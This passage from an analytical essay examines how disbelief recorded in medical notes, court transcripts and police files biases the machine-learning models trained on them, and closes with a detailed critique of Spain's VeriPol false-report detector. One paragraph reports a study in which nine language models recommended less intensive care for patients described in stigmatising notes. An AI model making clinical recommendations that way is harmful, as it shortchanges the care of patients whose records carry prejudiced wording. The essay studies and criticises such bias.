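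Individual cases sometimes supply such evidence. *Medical misogyny* (O'Donovan, Devaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman named Kathy whose heavy periods left her too faint to stand. Four medical professionals suggested she had anxiety. After nine months she pressed for an ultrasound scan, which showed fibroids that needed surgery, and she turned out to be anaemic. The paper draws on seven British reports about women's healthcare, in which patients repeatedly describe doctors who did not listen to them. One of these, the Cumberlege report of 2020, also found inaccurate or altered patient records. Inquiries hear mainly from people who have come to harm, so they cannot show how often doctors wrongly disbelieve women.

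### Race and gender together

A Black woman might face a kind of disbelief that neither Black men nor White women face, and separate comparisons by race and by gender could miss it. Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023), in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, looked for this in intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They counted four kinds of terms, including hearsay verbs and labels such as "faking". They classed a patient as wronged if the patient's total for one kind was more than a tenth of the highest total for any patient.

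The researchers found little or no disparity when they compared men with women, or one race with another. They then compared eight groups defined by race and gender combined, such as Black women and Asian men. They compared all 28 pairs of groups on four kinds of terms, making 112 comparisons. Of these, 110 violated one measure of fairness and 69 violated another.

The contrast is weak evidence because the tests differed in strictness. For race or gender alone, a pair passed if one group's rate was more than 80% of the other's. For the combined groups, the measure with 110 violations required the ratio of the two rates to be between e^(−0.01) and e^(0.01), or roughly 0.99 and 1.01. Rates of 20% and 21% would pass the first test and fail the second. The violations may therefore reflect only how strict the second test was.

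More than 80% of the patients were White, the researchers acknowledged that their cut-off of a tenth was arbitrary, and they ran no significance tests. On the stricter measure, White patients fared worst in the full data, but Black women fared worst when the team drew 500 records from each group. *See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2026) followed up with the same hospital's records, using an algorithm that infers possible causes from patterns of correlation. The algorithm linked race and age, but not gender, directly to judgement words such as "claims". The analysis did not include how ill the patients were.

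*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) analysed 1.8 million caregiver notes, about 502 million words, from the same database. The software counted words by category, which shows what caregivers wrote about but not whether they believed the patient. Negative emotion words made up 1.41% of the text for women and 1.39% for men, while words for body parts made up 1.86% and 1.90%. "Pain" appeared in 23% of notes on White patients, 20% of those on Black patients and 15% of those on Asian patients.

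Gender and ethnicity together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in the gender comparisons. Markowitz argues that small effects should be expected because everyday bias is usually subtle. But Markowitz also treats more emotion words as a sign of bias against women and fewer as a sign of bias against Black patients. Earlier research gives some support to each interpretation, but if both are accepted, few results would count as evidence against bias.

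Notes on Black women had the highest rate of "cognitive processing" words, such as "perhaps". Markowitz takes this to mean that doctors found these patients unfamiliar and were less certain about them. But the software's word counts are a poor measure of uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples about a Black patient, three of the eight words it counted are "lead", which in a heart tracing refers to an electrical recording.

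### How a doubting note affects the next reader

Practitioners who later read a patient's record may take a colleague's wording as fact. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of assessments in emergency departments, describes a practitioner who recast a patient's suicide attempt as "impulsive", although the patient disagreed. Once that description is in her file, it is likely to go unchallenged, and the next practitioner may underestimate the danger she is in.

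Goddu and colleagues tested the effect on readers in a 2018 experiment with 413 medical students and resident doctors. Each read one of two notes about a fictional 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical facts. In the neutral version he "still has 10/10 pain". In the other he is "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'", and the writer calls him narcotic dependent and mentions that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's.

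According to the *Correction to* their paper, readers of the stigmatising note scored 20.3 for their attitude to the patient, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral one, on a scale from 7 to 35. The residents, who were the only readers to choose treatments, averaged 4.7 after the stigmatising note and 5.3 after the neutral one, on a scale from 2 to 7 where a higher score means stronger pain relief. Many readers noticed the writer's hostility. Only 45% of those with the stigmatising note thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% of those with the neutral note. Even so, the stigmatising note influenced its readers as a group.

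The two notes differed in about 20 places, and the differences mixed doubt with blame and hints of poverty, so the experiment cannot show how much the doubt contributed. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these kinds of language, but their readers were language models. The researchers wrote neutral notes for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm. They then added between 1 and 21 phrases that expressed doubt ("claims"), blame ("noncompliant") or contempt ("narcotic-dependent"), without changing the vital signs or test results.

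All nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and other leading systems of early 2026, recommended less intensive care after reading stigmatising notes. Doubt, blame and contempt each changed decisions. One stigmatising sentence was enough, and more sentences had a larger effect. Longer reasoning reduced the bias somewhat, and having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less. The study gave higher scores to more treatment, so a lower score need not mean worse care. For knee pain, for example, the top score went to ordering a scan and also referring the patient to a surgeon. But the clinical facts stayed the same, so the wording should not have changed the recommendation in either direction.

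A patient can object to a remark in her notes only if she can see it. Since April 2021, American rules have required health organisations to give patients electronic access to their notes on request, with few exceptions. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* (Blease, Salmi and colleagues, 2021) reports that many clinicians in Sweden and the United States resisted such access because they expected patients to become confused or anxious. The paper treats this expectation as itself a testimonial injustice. One British doctor worried that colleagues would stop recording mismatches between a patient's symptoms and what the examination showed. If that happened, later readers would see less prejudice in the notes but lose some useful information, and researchers would find the remaining disbelief harder to measure.

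### Court transcripts of African American English

A record can also damage a speaker's credibility even if the person who made it did not doubt her. Rachel Jeantel testified at the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, who had shot the Black teenager Trayvon Martin. She spoke African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak and which has its own consistent grammar. Criminal Legal News quotes a juror who found her "hard to understand" and "not credible".

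Her treatment prompted *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), a study that tested court reporters in Philadelphia. Certification requires 95% or 98% accuracy, depending on the organisation, but the test does not cover nonstandard dialects. On everyday sentences in AAE, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right, according to Our Weekly (2019). Language Magazine adds that only 59.5% of the transcribed sentences were accurate and 11% made no sense. In 77% of cases, the reporters could not paraphrase what they had heard.

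The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) describes how one reporter mistranscribed the sentence "That cop partner been got transferred". The stressed "been" means the transfer happened a good while ago, but the reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." The error adds a nonexistent man to the transcript and removes the information about when the transfer happened. If the witness later says she knows nobody called Ben, a lawyer who has only the transcript may think she is contradicting herself.

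Jones and colleagues warn that such errors can change the official account of who did what. The error rate in real trials could be lower, because a reporter can use the rest of the testimony as context and can ask a witness to repeat something, although she has no reason to ask if she is sure she heard "Ben".

### Complaints that police call "unfounded"

Police can record their disbelief under a formal category. In American crime statistics, an "unfounded" complaint is one that police have investigated and judged false or baseless. The category can therefore include both deliberate lies and honest reports of events that do not meet the legal definition of a crime. An officer who merely doubts a woman's rape report, perhaps because she had been drinking or waited a week to come forward, may also use it. Later readers cannot tell from the word alone which of these happened.

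The problem is especially serious for sexual assault, which often has no other witnesses, so much depends on whether the officer believes the complainant. Kathy's scan eventually proved her doctors wrong, but when police close a complaint as unfounded, they usually stop looking for evidence, so nobody may ever find the evidence that would have proved the officer wrong.

This can distort the record. Suppose two groups of women each make 200 complaints, and 10 in each group are false. Officers correctly label those 10 "unfounded", but they also disbelieve and mislabel 5 true complaints from the first group and 25 from the second. The unfounded rates are then 7.5% and 17.5%, although 5% of complaints are false in both groups. An analyst who treats "unfounded" as a count of lies will conclude that the second group lies more than twice as often, and a model trained on the label may learn the same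 error.

Officers can also accept a false complaint, so the unfounded rate is not a reliable upper limit on how many complaints are lies. To estimate how often the classification is wrong, researchers would need to check the files against evidence that does not depend on the officer's opinion, such as messages, witness statements and forensic results. But an officer who disbelieved the complainant from the start may have collected little of this evidence.

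## How a model learns and enlarges the bias in its records

As with complaints that police wrongly mark "unfounded", officials' mistakes can make one group look less truthful than another. A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let p be the share of reports that really are false. Let a be the chance that an official records a truthful report as false, and b the chance that he records a false report as true. The reports on file as false then consist of the false ones that officials caught, p(1 − b), and the truthful ones that they disbelieved, a(1 − p). Together these come to

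recorded rate = a + (1 − a − b) × p.

Suppose that 10% of reports are false in each of two groups, and that b is 10% in both. But a is 5% in the first group and 15% in the second. For every 1,000 reports from each group, the file looks like this:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Really false | 100 | 100 |
| False reports recorded as false | 90 | 90 |
| Truthful reports recorded as false | 45 | 135 |
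| All reports recorded as false | 135 (13.5%) | 225 (22.5%) |

This is label bias, which means error in the labels that is more frequent, or runs in a different direction, for one group than for another. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect diagnostic tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* rearranges it to recover the true rate:

p = (recorded rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

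For the second group this gives (0.225 − 0.15)/0.75, or 10%, which is the correct rate. But the analyst has to know a and b for each group. If she assumes that officials treat the second group as they treat the first, she gets (0.225 − 0.05)/0.85 and concludes that 21% of the second group's reports are false.

If the only useful information in the features is each person's group, the most accurate model trained on these records gives every report from the first group a score of 13.5% and every report from the second a score of 22.5%. An agency that sets its threshold at 20% will flag all 1,000 reports from the second group, 900 of which are truthful. It will flag none from the first group and so miss all 100 false reports there.

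Real features usually carry information about the individual report as well. If officials' errors depend only on the group and on whether the report is true, the formula also holds for each kind of report within a group, with p as the chance that a report of that kind is false. A report with a score of 20% then actually has a 17.6% chance of being false in the first group and a 6.7% chance in the second. The model would flag a complainant from the second group on much weaker evidence.

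### Why the usual tests miss it

Developers normally test the finished model on records they have kept back, but the same officials labelled those records. The model gives every report from the second group a score of 22.5%, and 22.5% of those reports are labelled "false", so it looks perfectly calibrated. Only 10% are actually false. More records of the same kind would only bring the model's estimate closer to 22.5%.

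A model that flagged only the really false reports would do badly on this test. It would seem to miss a third of the false reports in the first group (45 out of 135) and 60% in the second (135 out of 225). An agency might well reject it as inaccurate and unfair.

Most methods for making models fair equalise a model's predictions across groups and assume that the training data is accurate, as *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) points out. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, show what can go wrong when it isn't. They took census data on income, reversed 30% of the women's labels at random, and required the model to correctly identify the same share of recorded high earners among women as among men. Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose labels were unchanged.

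Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for a model whose error rates, as measured by the labels, are equal for two groups. The real gap between the groups' error rates is then proportional to the difference in their label errors. The derivation assumes that the truth affects the model's output only through the recorded label. That assumption fails for a model that picks up genuine signs of a false report, so the exact proportion is doubtful, but equal measured error rates can still hide a real gap.

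Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how much label bias it would take to overturn the result of a fairness test. Their main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Researchers test it against new arrests because nobody can observe all new offences. Suppose that another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the true reoffending rates for black and white defendants equal. Under most assumptions about who those people were, the racial gaps in error rates would be larger than the ones measured with arrests. Fogliato and colleagues cannot tell from the arrest data whether such people exist.

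### Selection

Officials do not investigate every report, and prejudice may decide which ones they look into. Suppose again that each group makes 1,000 reports and that 100 are false. Officials investigate 200 reports from the first group, only where they have strong grounds, and find 50 false ones. They investigate 600 from the second group, often on slight grounds, and find 80. Assume for now that every investigation reaches the right answer. A developer can use these files in different ways:

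| What the model learns to predict | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officials investigate a report | 20% | 60% |
| Whether a report is on file as false, counting uninvestigated reports as genuine | 5% | 8% |
| Whether an investigated report turns out false | 25% | 13% |

The model would rate the second group as more suspect in the first two cases and as less suspect in the third. The economists Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved the third result for police searches in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Officers who are prejudiced against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion, so a smaller share of those searches turn up anything illegal. A model trained only on the results of searches will therefore rate Black pedestrians as less risky the more prejudiced the officers were. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It can also happen in hiring. If a prejudiced manager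 hires only outstanding Black applicants, a model trained on employees' performance learns that Black employees do well.

They checked the result with New York police records from 2008 to 2013, covering more than 350,000 searches. They left out some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on what the searches found placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models trained to predict who was searched, or trained with unsearched people counted as carrying nothing, placed more Black pedestrians in that half.

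The proof assumes that the outcome is measured without bias. This is reasonable for a search, since the officer either finds a knife or doesn't, unless he plants or ignores evidence. It is much less safe for a rape complaint or a benefit claim, where the investigator who doubted the speaker often decides what goes on file. If investigators in the example also wrongly called 5% of the first group's truthful reports false and 20% of the second group's, this label bias would change the 25% and 13% in the last row to 29% and 31%, cancelling the reversal.

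### Proxies

An agency might delete race and gender from its data before training, but this often fails because other features reveal a person's group. Suppose that the two groups with recorded rates of 13.5% and 22.5% are equally large, and that 80% of the second group and 20% of the first live in one postcode. A model trained only on postcodes learns a rate of 20.7% for that postcode and 15.3% for everywhere else. With the threshold at 20%, it flags 80% of the second group and 20% of the first, whose members are flagged because of their neighbours' records. If the split were 60% and 40%, the rate in that postcode would be 18.9% and the model would flag nobody. A single postcode may not reveal much, but names, schools, jobs and turns of phrase can together reveal a good deal.

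In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much proxies matter on seven common datasets, including records on income, credit and chest X-rays. They took members of a disadvantaged group who had the more favourable label, such as a high income, changed some or all of those labels in the training data, and tested the models on unaltered labels. Before any relabelling, the model trained on the income data recognised high earners 8 percentage points less often among women than among men. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers relabelled 20% of the high-earning women, and to 55 when they relabelled all of them.

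The damage was greatest where other features predicted group membership well. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, relabelling made no statistically significant difference to the gap, even when the researchers altered every favourable label in the disadvantaged group. The features in those datasets did not clearly distinguish the people whose labels were wrong, so the models made more errors about the advantaged group too. When the researchers removed the most revealing features one at a time, the altered labels widened the gap less.

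Ceccon and colleagues also cut the number of records on the disadvantaged group, in some cases to zero, and in most datasets this hardly changed the gap. With 20% of the favourable labels altered, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. Most of those differences were within the variation between training runs, so they don't show that exclusion is better. But the results make it doubtful that an agency can fix a biased model by collecting more records from the same officials.

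Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found the same dependence on proxies in breast X-rays. They grouped the images by make of scanner, which a model could identify perfectly from the images. They then relabelled some dense breast tissue as not dense in the images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up under 3% of the total. The model's success rate at recognising dense tissue fell from 92% to 75% for those scanners and barely changed for the others. When they instead altered the labels of a randomly chosen third of the images, which the model could not distinguish from the rest, its success rate was about the same for both groups.

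Giving a model an extra feature, such as neighbourhood, can make its risk scores worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that is trained on arrests and uses neighbourhood as a feature gives them the higher score.

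The same can happen with credibility records. If two women each have one earlier complaint recorded as unfounded, and the police in one woman's district use that label more readily, the label is weaker evidence about her credibility. But a model given each woman's district would predict that she is more likely than the other woman to get the label again, and would rate her as less credible.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove when a developer should leave such a feature out. Among people who are alike on the other features, the feature may go with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. In either case, under fairly mild conditions, adding the feature improves predictions of the record and worsens predictions of the truth. The developer can calculate from the data whether the feature goes with a higher or lower recorded outcome, but usually has to make an assumption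 about the true one. The same problem arises whenever a developer predicts a convenient substitute, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill she is.

### Word associations

A language model can pick up prejudice from text that nobody has labelled true or false, because it learns which words writers tend to use about which people. A model trained on the 13 million medical notes that Beach and colleagues analysed would probably write "claims" or "poor historian" a little more often for Black patients. It would not need a field for race if the rest of the note revealed the patient's race.

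*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that language models associated women with homemaking and men with programming, and that models had misidentified female doctors as nurses. Such an association could lower a model's estimate of a woman's competence before it processes anything she has said.

Still, an association is not always a stereotype. The same researchers asked 80 people in the United States which everyday objects they considered stereotypically linked to men or women. Only 13 of 80 objects got a yes from more than half of those asked. Nobody chose the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated its association with men as a stereotype. To show that an association affects credibility, a researcher has to change the speaker's group and check whether the model judges the statement differently.

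### Thresholds and weak evidence

A model can also enlarge the bias in its records. In the first example, a threshold turned a 9-percentage-point difference between two scores into a 100-point difference between two flagging rates. Developers can make this worse by using biased records to choose the threshold.

Stanley and colleagues set their threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of the images without dense tissue. They then altered labels for the Hologic scanners, which had produced 89% of the images. The model still recognised 90% of the dense tissue in Hologic images when the threshold was chosen on correct labels, but only 52% when it was chosen on the altered ones. Many dense images now carried the wrong label, so flagging them counted as a mistake, and the procedure raised the threshold to avoid these supposed mistakes.

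A classifier also relies more on an overall tendency in its labels when its features tell it little. If 53% of the labels are "false" and the features are useless, answering "false" every time is right 53% of the time, while answering "false" at random in 53% of cases is right only about 50% of the time. The more accurate strategy therefore raises the share of "false" answers from 53% to 100%.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows that a model can learn and enlarge a bias in its training data. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

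To find out why, the researchers trained the classifier on other labels with the same small bias. It answered "more sad" 53% of the time when the labels were otherwise correct, and every time when they were otherwise random. This bias favoured an answer rather than a social group, but the arithmetic is the same. In credibility judgements, the effect should be strongest for complaints with no witnesses or physical evidence, because the model then has the least other information to weigh against a group's recorded rate. An agency could avoid some of this effect by showing officials the score instead of a flag, since 53% looks much less damning.

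### Feedback into new records

Agencies retrain their models on new records, which the old model's decisions may have shaped. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to areas where they have found crime before. It compares the process to drawing balls from an urn, where each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of that colour.

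An area therefore gains a ball only if the officer goes there and finds something. Suppose she finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B gains balls slightly faster, so she goes there more often and adds still more balls for B. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run she will go only to B, although B has only about 52% of the crime. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of her visits depends on the starting records and on luck, and it has no tendency to return to half and half.

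They ran a version of this with data from two districts in Oakland, California. When the records contained only what officers had found themselves, the simulation eventually sent every patrol to one district, although its fair share was 57%.

Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because those reports come in regardless of where the officer is. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, then under the paper's formula 53.6% of patrols in the example above go to B, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which the researchers doubt.

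An agency that investigates the reports its model flags is in a similar position to the police in this example. Its investigators may also know about the flag and become more inclined to disbelieve the report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this raises a in the second group from 15% to 25%. Officials become less suspicious of the first group, so a falls to 2% and b rises to 50%. By the formula, the new records would show 6.8% false reports in the first group and 31.5% in the second. The next model would learn a gap of nearly 25 points instead of 9, although 10% of reports would still be false in both groups.

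### People who pick up a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether people learn from a biased model. A new group of 50 participants judged sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer each time and could then change their own. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the classifier disagreed with them, compared with 11% for another group who saw other people's answers.

The classifier also affected the answers participants gave before they saw its answer. These were "more sad" 50% of the time at the start and 61% by the last of six rounds. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. In a separate task with moving dots, participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

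The researchers got a similar result with pictures of people. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38% afterwards. There was no significant change among participants who saw abstract patterns instead.

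Wang, Bai and colleagues found much less influence. They showed people image-search results with errors that fitted a stereotype, such as pictures of women that the software had wrongly tagged as containing an oven. Participants, especially women, found such errors harmful, but their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour towards the group hardly changed. One difference is that Glickman and Sharot had people judge the same thing the machine had just judged, often hundreds of times. A caseworker who reads a model's verdict on every claim is in a similar position. But neither team measured whether people came to believe a speaker less, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts. If it lasts, caseworkers will carry the model's bias into files they write without using it.

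### When a model is less biased than people

A model trained on prejudiced people's records can still be fairer than they are. The best case is when the label comes from evidence that the doubting person did not control. If a clinic trains a model on what scans showed, and not on whether doctors thought the patient was exaggerating, the doctors' disbelief cannot directly affect the label, but it can still affect who gets a scan. The model may then favour the group they doubted, which is called bias reversal and is also an error. If the developer counts unscanned patients as healthy, the model will reproduce the doctors' bias.

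Even with biased labels, a model may treat people more equally than officials do if it cannot infer which group a person belongs to. In the first example, officials disbelieved three times as many truthful people in the second group as in the first. A model with no proxies for group membership would give both groups an average score of 18%, which is too high for both but no higher for the second group than for the first. The developer would also need to choose the threshold using checked labels and keep flagged cases from dominating the next round of training data.

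Accurate models can also improve people's own judgement. In the moving-dots task, participants estimated what share of the dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

A model also applies one standard to everybody, whereas officials differ. Suppose half the officials wrongly disbelieve 5% of truthful people from the second group, and the other half 25%. A model trained on all their files learns the average, 15%. People who would have faced a harsher official may be better off with the model, but those who would have faced a fairer one may be worse off.

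## Systems built to detect lies

In October 2018 Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, a program that read robbery reports and estimated how likely each was to be false. The police suspected that many people invented muggings to claim insurance money for a phone or a handbag. Falsely reporting a crime is an offence in Spain, and investigating false reports wastes officers' time.

Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues trained VeriPol on 1,122 reports from 2015, 534 labelled "true" and 588 labelled "false", as they describe in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (2018). One officer with long experience of interrogation spent two years classifying reports, and the team dropped many that he could not classify with confidence. According to a 2019 *Scientific American* article, reprinted by UC Santa Barbara, all the reports came from closed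 cases, in which either a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to making the story up.

### From words to a score

The software first reduced each word to its dictionary form and removed common words such as articles. It also removed the names of provinces and regions. The share of robbery reports that police identified as false ranged from 0% to 20% across Spain, and experts attributed this to differences between police departments, not between citizens. The team saw that police behaviour could distort the labels in this way, and removed the place names to try to keep that distortion out of the model.

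The program then counted the remaining words, the parts of speech and the sentences. It discarded words that appeared in 1% of reports or fewer. A first regression picked out the most useful features, and a second gave each of them a weight, w. For a report with features x₁, x₂ and so on, the score is

probability that the report is false = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.1513 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A report counts as false if the score is above 0.5. If the word "lawyer" appears, it adds 0.4307 to z, which multiplies the odds that the report is false by 1.54. "Bus" subtracts 0.5166 and multiplies the odds by 0.60. These are some of the other words on the published list, translated from Spanish:

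| Subject | Words that raise the score | Words that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | "helmet", "behind", "shoulder" | "beard", "hair", "to wrestle" |
| The stolen goods | "iPhone", "cash", "two hundred" | "pendant", "chain" |
| Help and consequences | "insurance", "company" | "doctor", "neighbour", "friend" |

Short reports and reports with many negations, such as "could not see", also score higher. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that truthful people describe the attacker and the struggle, while liars dwell on the property and say little that anyone could check.

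Another possible explanation is that VeriPol partly learned to distinguish robberies that police can solve from those they can't. More than 81% of the robberies recorded in 2015 remained unsolved. If every "true" report in the training data came from a case with a convicted thief, those reports probably came disproportionately from victims who had seen a face or had a witness. A woman robbed from behind by a stranger in a motorcycle helmet can tell the police much less about the thief, so her case is less likely to end in a conviction and her report is less likely to enter the training data.

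Two of the words that lower VeriPol's falsehood score are "Chinese" and a word translated as "brunette/dark-skinned". The second appears among the words for describing a person, along with "thin" and "beard", so it may lower the score because truthful victims describe their attackers. The effect is small, multiplying the odds of falsehood by 0.90, but VeriPol would still rate a complaint as slightly more likely to be true if the complainant said that a dark-skinned man had robbed her.

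### Whose words VeriPol read

VeriPol analysed reports that officers wrote after listening to complainants, not the complainants' own words. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* (2020) quotes one officer as saying, "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says." Part of the VeriPol training taught officers to write in a way that the software could process.

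A University of Valencia team studied VeriPol and two other tools for a human rights organisation, finishing its research in November 2022 (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*). One of its main objections was that an officer's doubts may affect how he writes the report, even if he doesn't notice (Martínez Garay, 2025, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, the Spanish edition). An officer who thinks a man is lying may ask fewer questions and record fewer details. VeriPol then gives the short, vague report a high score, which looks like independent support for the officer's suspicion.

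The police told the Valencia team that they knew about this problem and that it was one reason the score was never binding. Investigators could run VeriPol by pressing a button and were free to ignore the result. The team replied that an officer who has seen a high score may still treat the complainant differently.

### Error rates and base rates

VeriPol classified 91.5% of the 1,122 reports correctly. It wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true reports as false, or 9.7%, and missed 43 of the 588 false ones, or 7.3%. The researchers tested it on each report after training it on the others. The paper leaves unclear whether they had used the whole collection to choose the features. If they had, each report would have influenced its own test and the accuracy would be too high. They also left out the uncertain reports, which made the test easier than police work.

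Even so, VeriPol did much better than two police experts who classified 659 of the reports from the text alone. One expert wrongly disbelieved 37% of the true reports and the other 61%, compared with 11% for VeriPol. The software had the advantage of learning from reports labelled in the same way as those in the test. But if officers with only a file to go on perform like these experts, a truthful victim could have been better off with the software.

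VeriPol's precision also depends on the base rate of false reports, which nobody knows. Police proved 3.98% of the robbery reports from 2015 to be false, about 1 in 25. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues suspected that the real share was far higher, because most robberies went unsolved and because the department that was best at finding false reports had put the figure at 57.68%. Applied to 10,000 reports, the published error rates give these results:

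| Share of reports that are false | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (1 in 25) | 371 | 935 | 28% |
| 52% (the training data) | 4,857 | 463 | 91% |
| 57.68% (the highest department) | 5,346 | 412 | 93% |

At the lowest rate of false reports, seven in ten of the people VeriPol flagged would be telling the truth. According to AlgorithmWatch, VeriPol flags 5% of true reports and misses 11% of false ones, which does not match the paper's results. Even with those error rates, only 43% of flagged reports would be false if 1 report in 25 were false.

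The argument for the 57.68% figure is weak. As Martínez Garay observes, a robbery may go unsolved because the thief was a stranger and the attack took seconds. One department's figure is also poor evidence about the whole country, since that department may have had unusual cases or been unusually quick to disbelieve people. But the 3.98% figure includes only the lies that police could prove, so the true figure is probably higher.

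A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, because most of the truthful reports that VeriPol flagged had scores close to 0.5. The researchers advised officers to adjust the threshold or use the score only to decide which cases to look at first. A source at the Interior Ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about 1 complaint in 20. With a false positive rate of 9.7%, it would have flagged nearly 1 in 10 even if every complainant had been honest. The police may have used a higher threshold, the program may have behaved differently outside the test, or the source may have meant something else, such as the share of complaints run through VeriPol that led to a case for inventing a crime, which was 4.7% in 2019.

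### What the confessions prove

In June 2017 the team tested VeriPol for five days in Murcia and another five in Málaga. Officers interrogated complainants whose reports had received high scores, and 83.54% of them confessed to inventing the robbery. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as a minimum for VeriPol's precision, because some liars may not have confessed.

That would follow only if officers had questioned everyone whose report VeriPol flagged, or a random selection of them, and if no truthful person had confessed. The paper doesn't give the number of reports VeriPol flagged. If officers chose the most suspicious ones, the result reflects their judgement as well as VeriPol's classifications. If they chose at random, about 35% of all the reports would have to have been false to produce 83.54% at the published error rates.

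False confessions probably can't account for most of the result. Even if every liar confessed and half of the truthful people did too, which would be a shocking rate, about two thirds of those questioned would have been liars. The pilot is therefore fairly good evidence that most of the people questioned had lied. It is much weaker evidence that VeriPol found them, because the officers didn't question a comparison group of people with low scores. The officers also knew the scores, and an officer who expects a lie may press harder for a confession.

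The pilot's other main result was a rise in the number of false reports police uncovered, to 80 in the paper's table from an average of about 15 for the whole of June in earlier years. (The text gives 25 for Murcia and 39 for Málaga, or 64 in all.) But police ran VeriPol on every open robbery case from 2017 as well as the new ones, so officers were working through months of old reports. Two visiting experts in false reports also supervised in each city.

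Police recorded a report as false only if the complainant confessed. This gave truthful people some protection, since a high score alone could not get their report labelled false. But someone who had just been robbed might still have to go back to the station and answer questions as a suspect. If she stuck to her story, the published figures would not distinguish her from a liar who refused to confess.

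### Decline and withdrawal

Police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol in 2019 but only 3,762 in 2022, up to October. They told the Valencia team that they did not want to encourage its use until somebody updated it. The developers had let the police use VeriPol for free but wanted payment for monitoring and updating it, and the two sides had not yet signed an agreement. Apart from about a thousand reports added in the first year, VeriPol still relied on reports from 2015, so it judged complaints by what people stole that year and how officers wrote about it.

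The police also hoped that publicity about VeriPol would deter people from lying. Recorded cases of invented robberies fell from 1,306 in 2018 to 510 in 2022 (up to October). But they had been falling since 2015, and the pandemic kept people off the streets in 2020. Changes in the law and a 2018 Supreme Court ruling had also made it harder to prosecute people for inventing a robbery by an unknown thief, so officers may have had less reason to look for such cases.

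The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*. The Interior Ministry said this was because VeriPol's results were not valid in court. It did not give the Valencia report, which had appeared a few weeks earlier, as a reason. It also refused to tell Civio how many complaints VeriPol had flagged.

Nobody has published a test of whether VeriPol treated people differently by race, class or gender. The Valencia team asked whether the training reports represented people of different ages, backgrounds and regions, and the police answered that they must, but gave no evidence. VeriPol may have disadvantaged people who speak little Spanish, because they may give shorter accounts through an interpreter, and it rated short reports as more likely to be false. But officers rewrote everybody's words in a similar official style, which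 could have hidden some differences between speakers. To find out, researchers would need to know each complainant's group and compare how often VeriPol flagged truthful people in each one.

### Gender in courtroom videos

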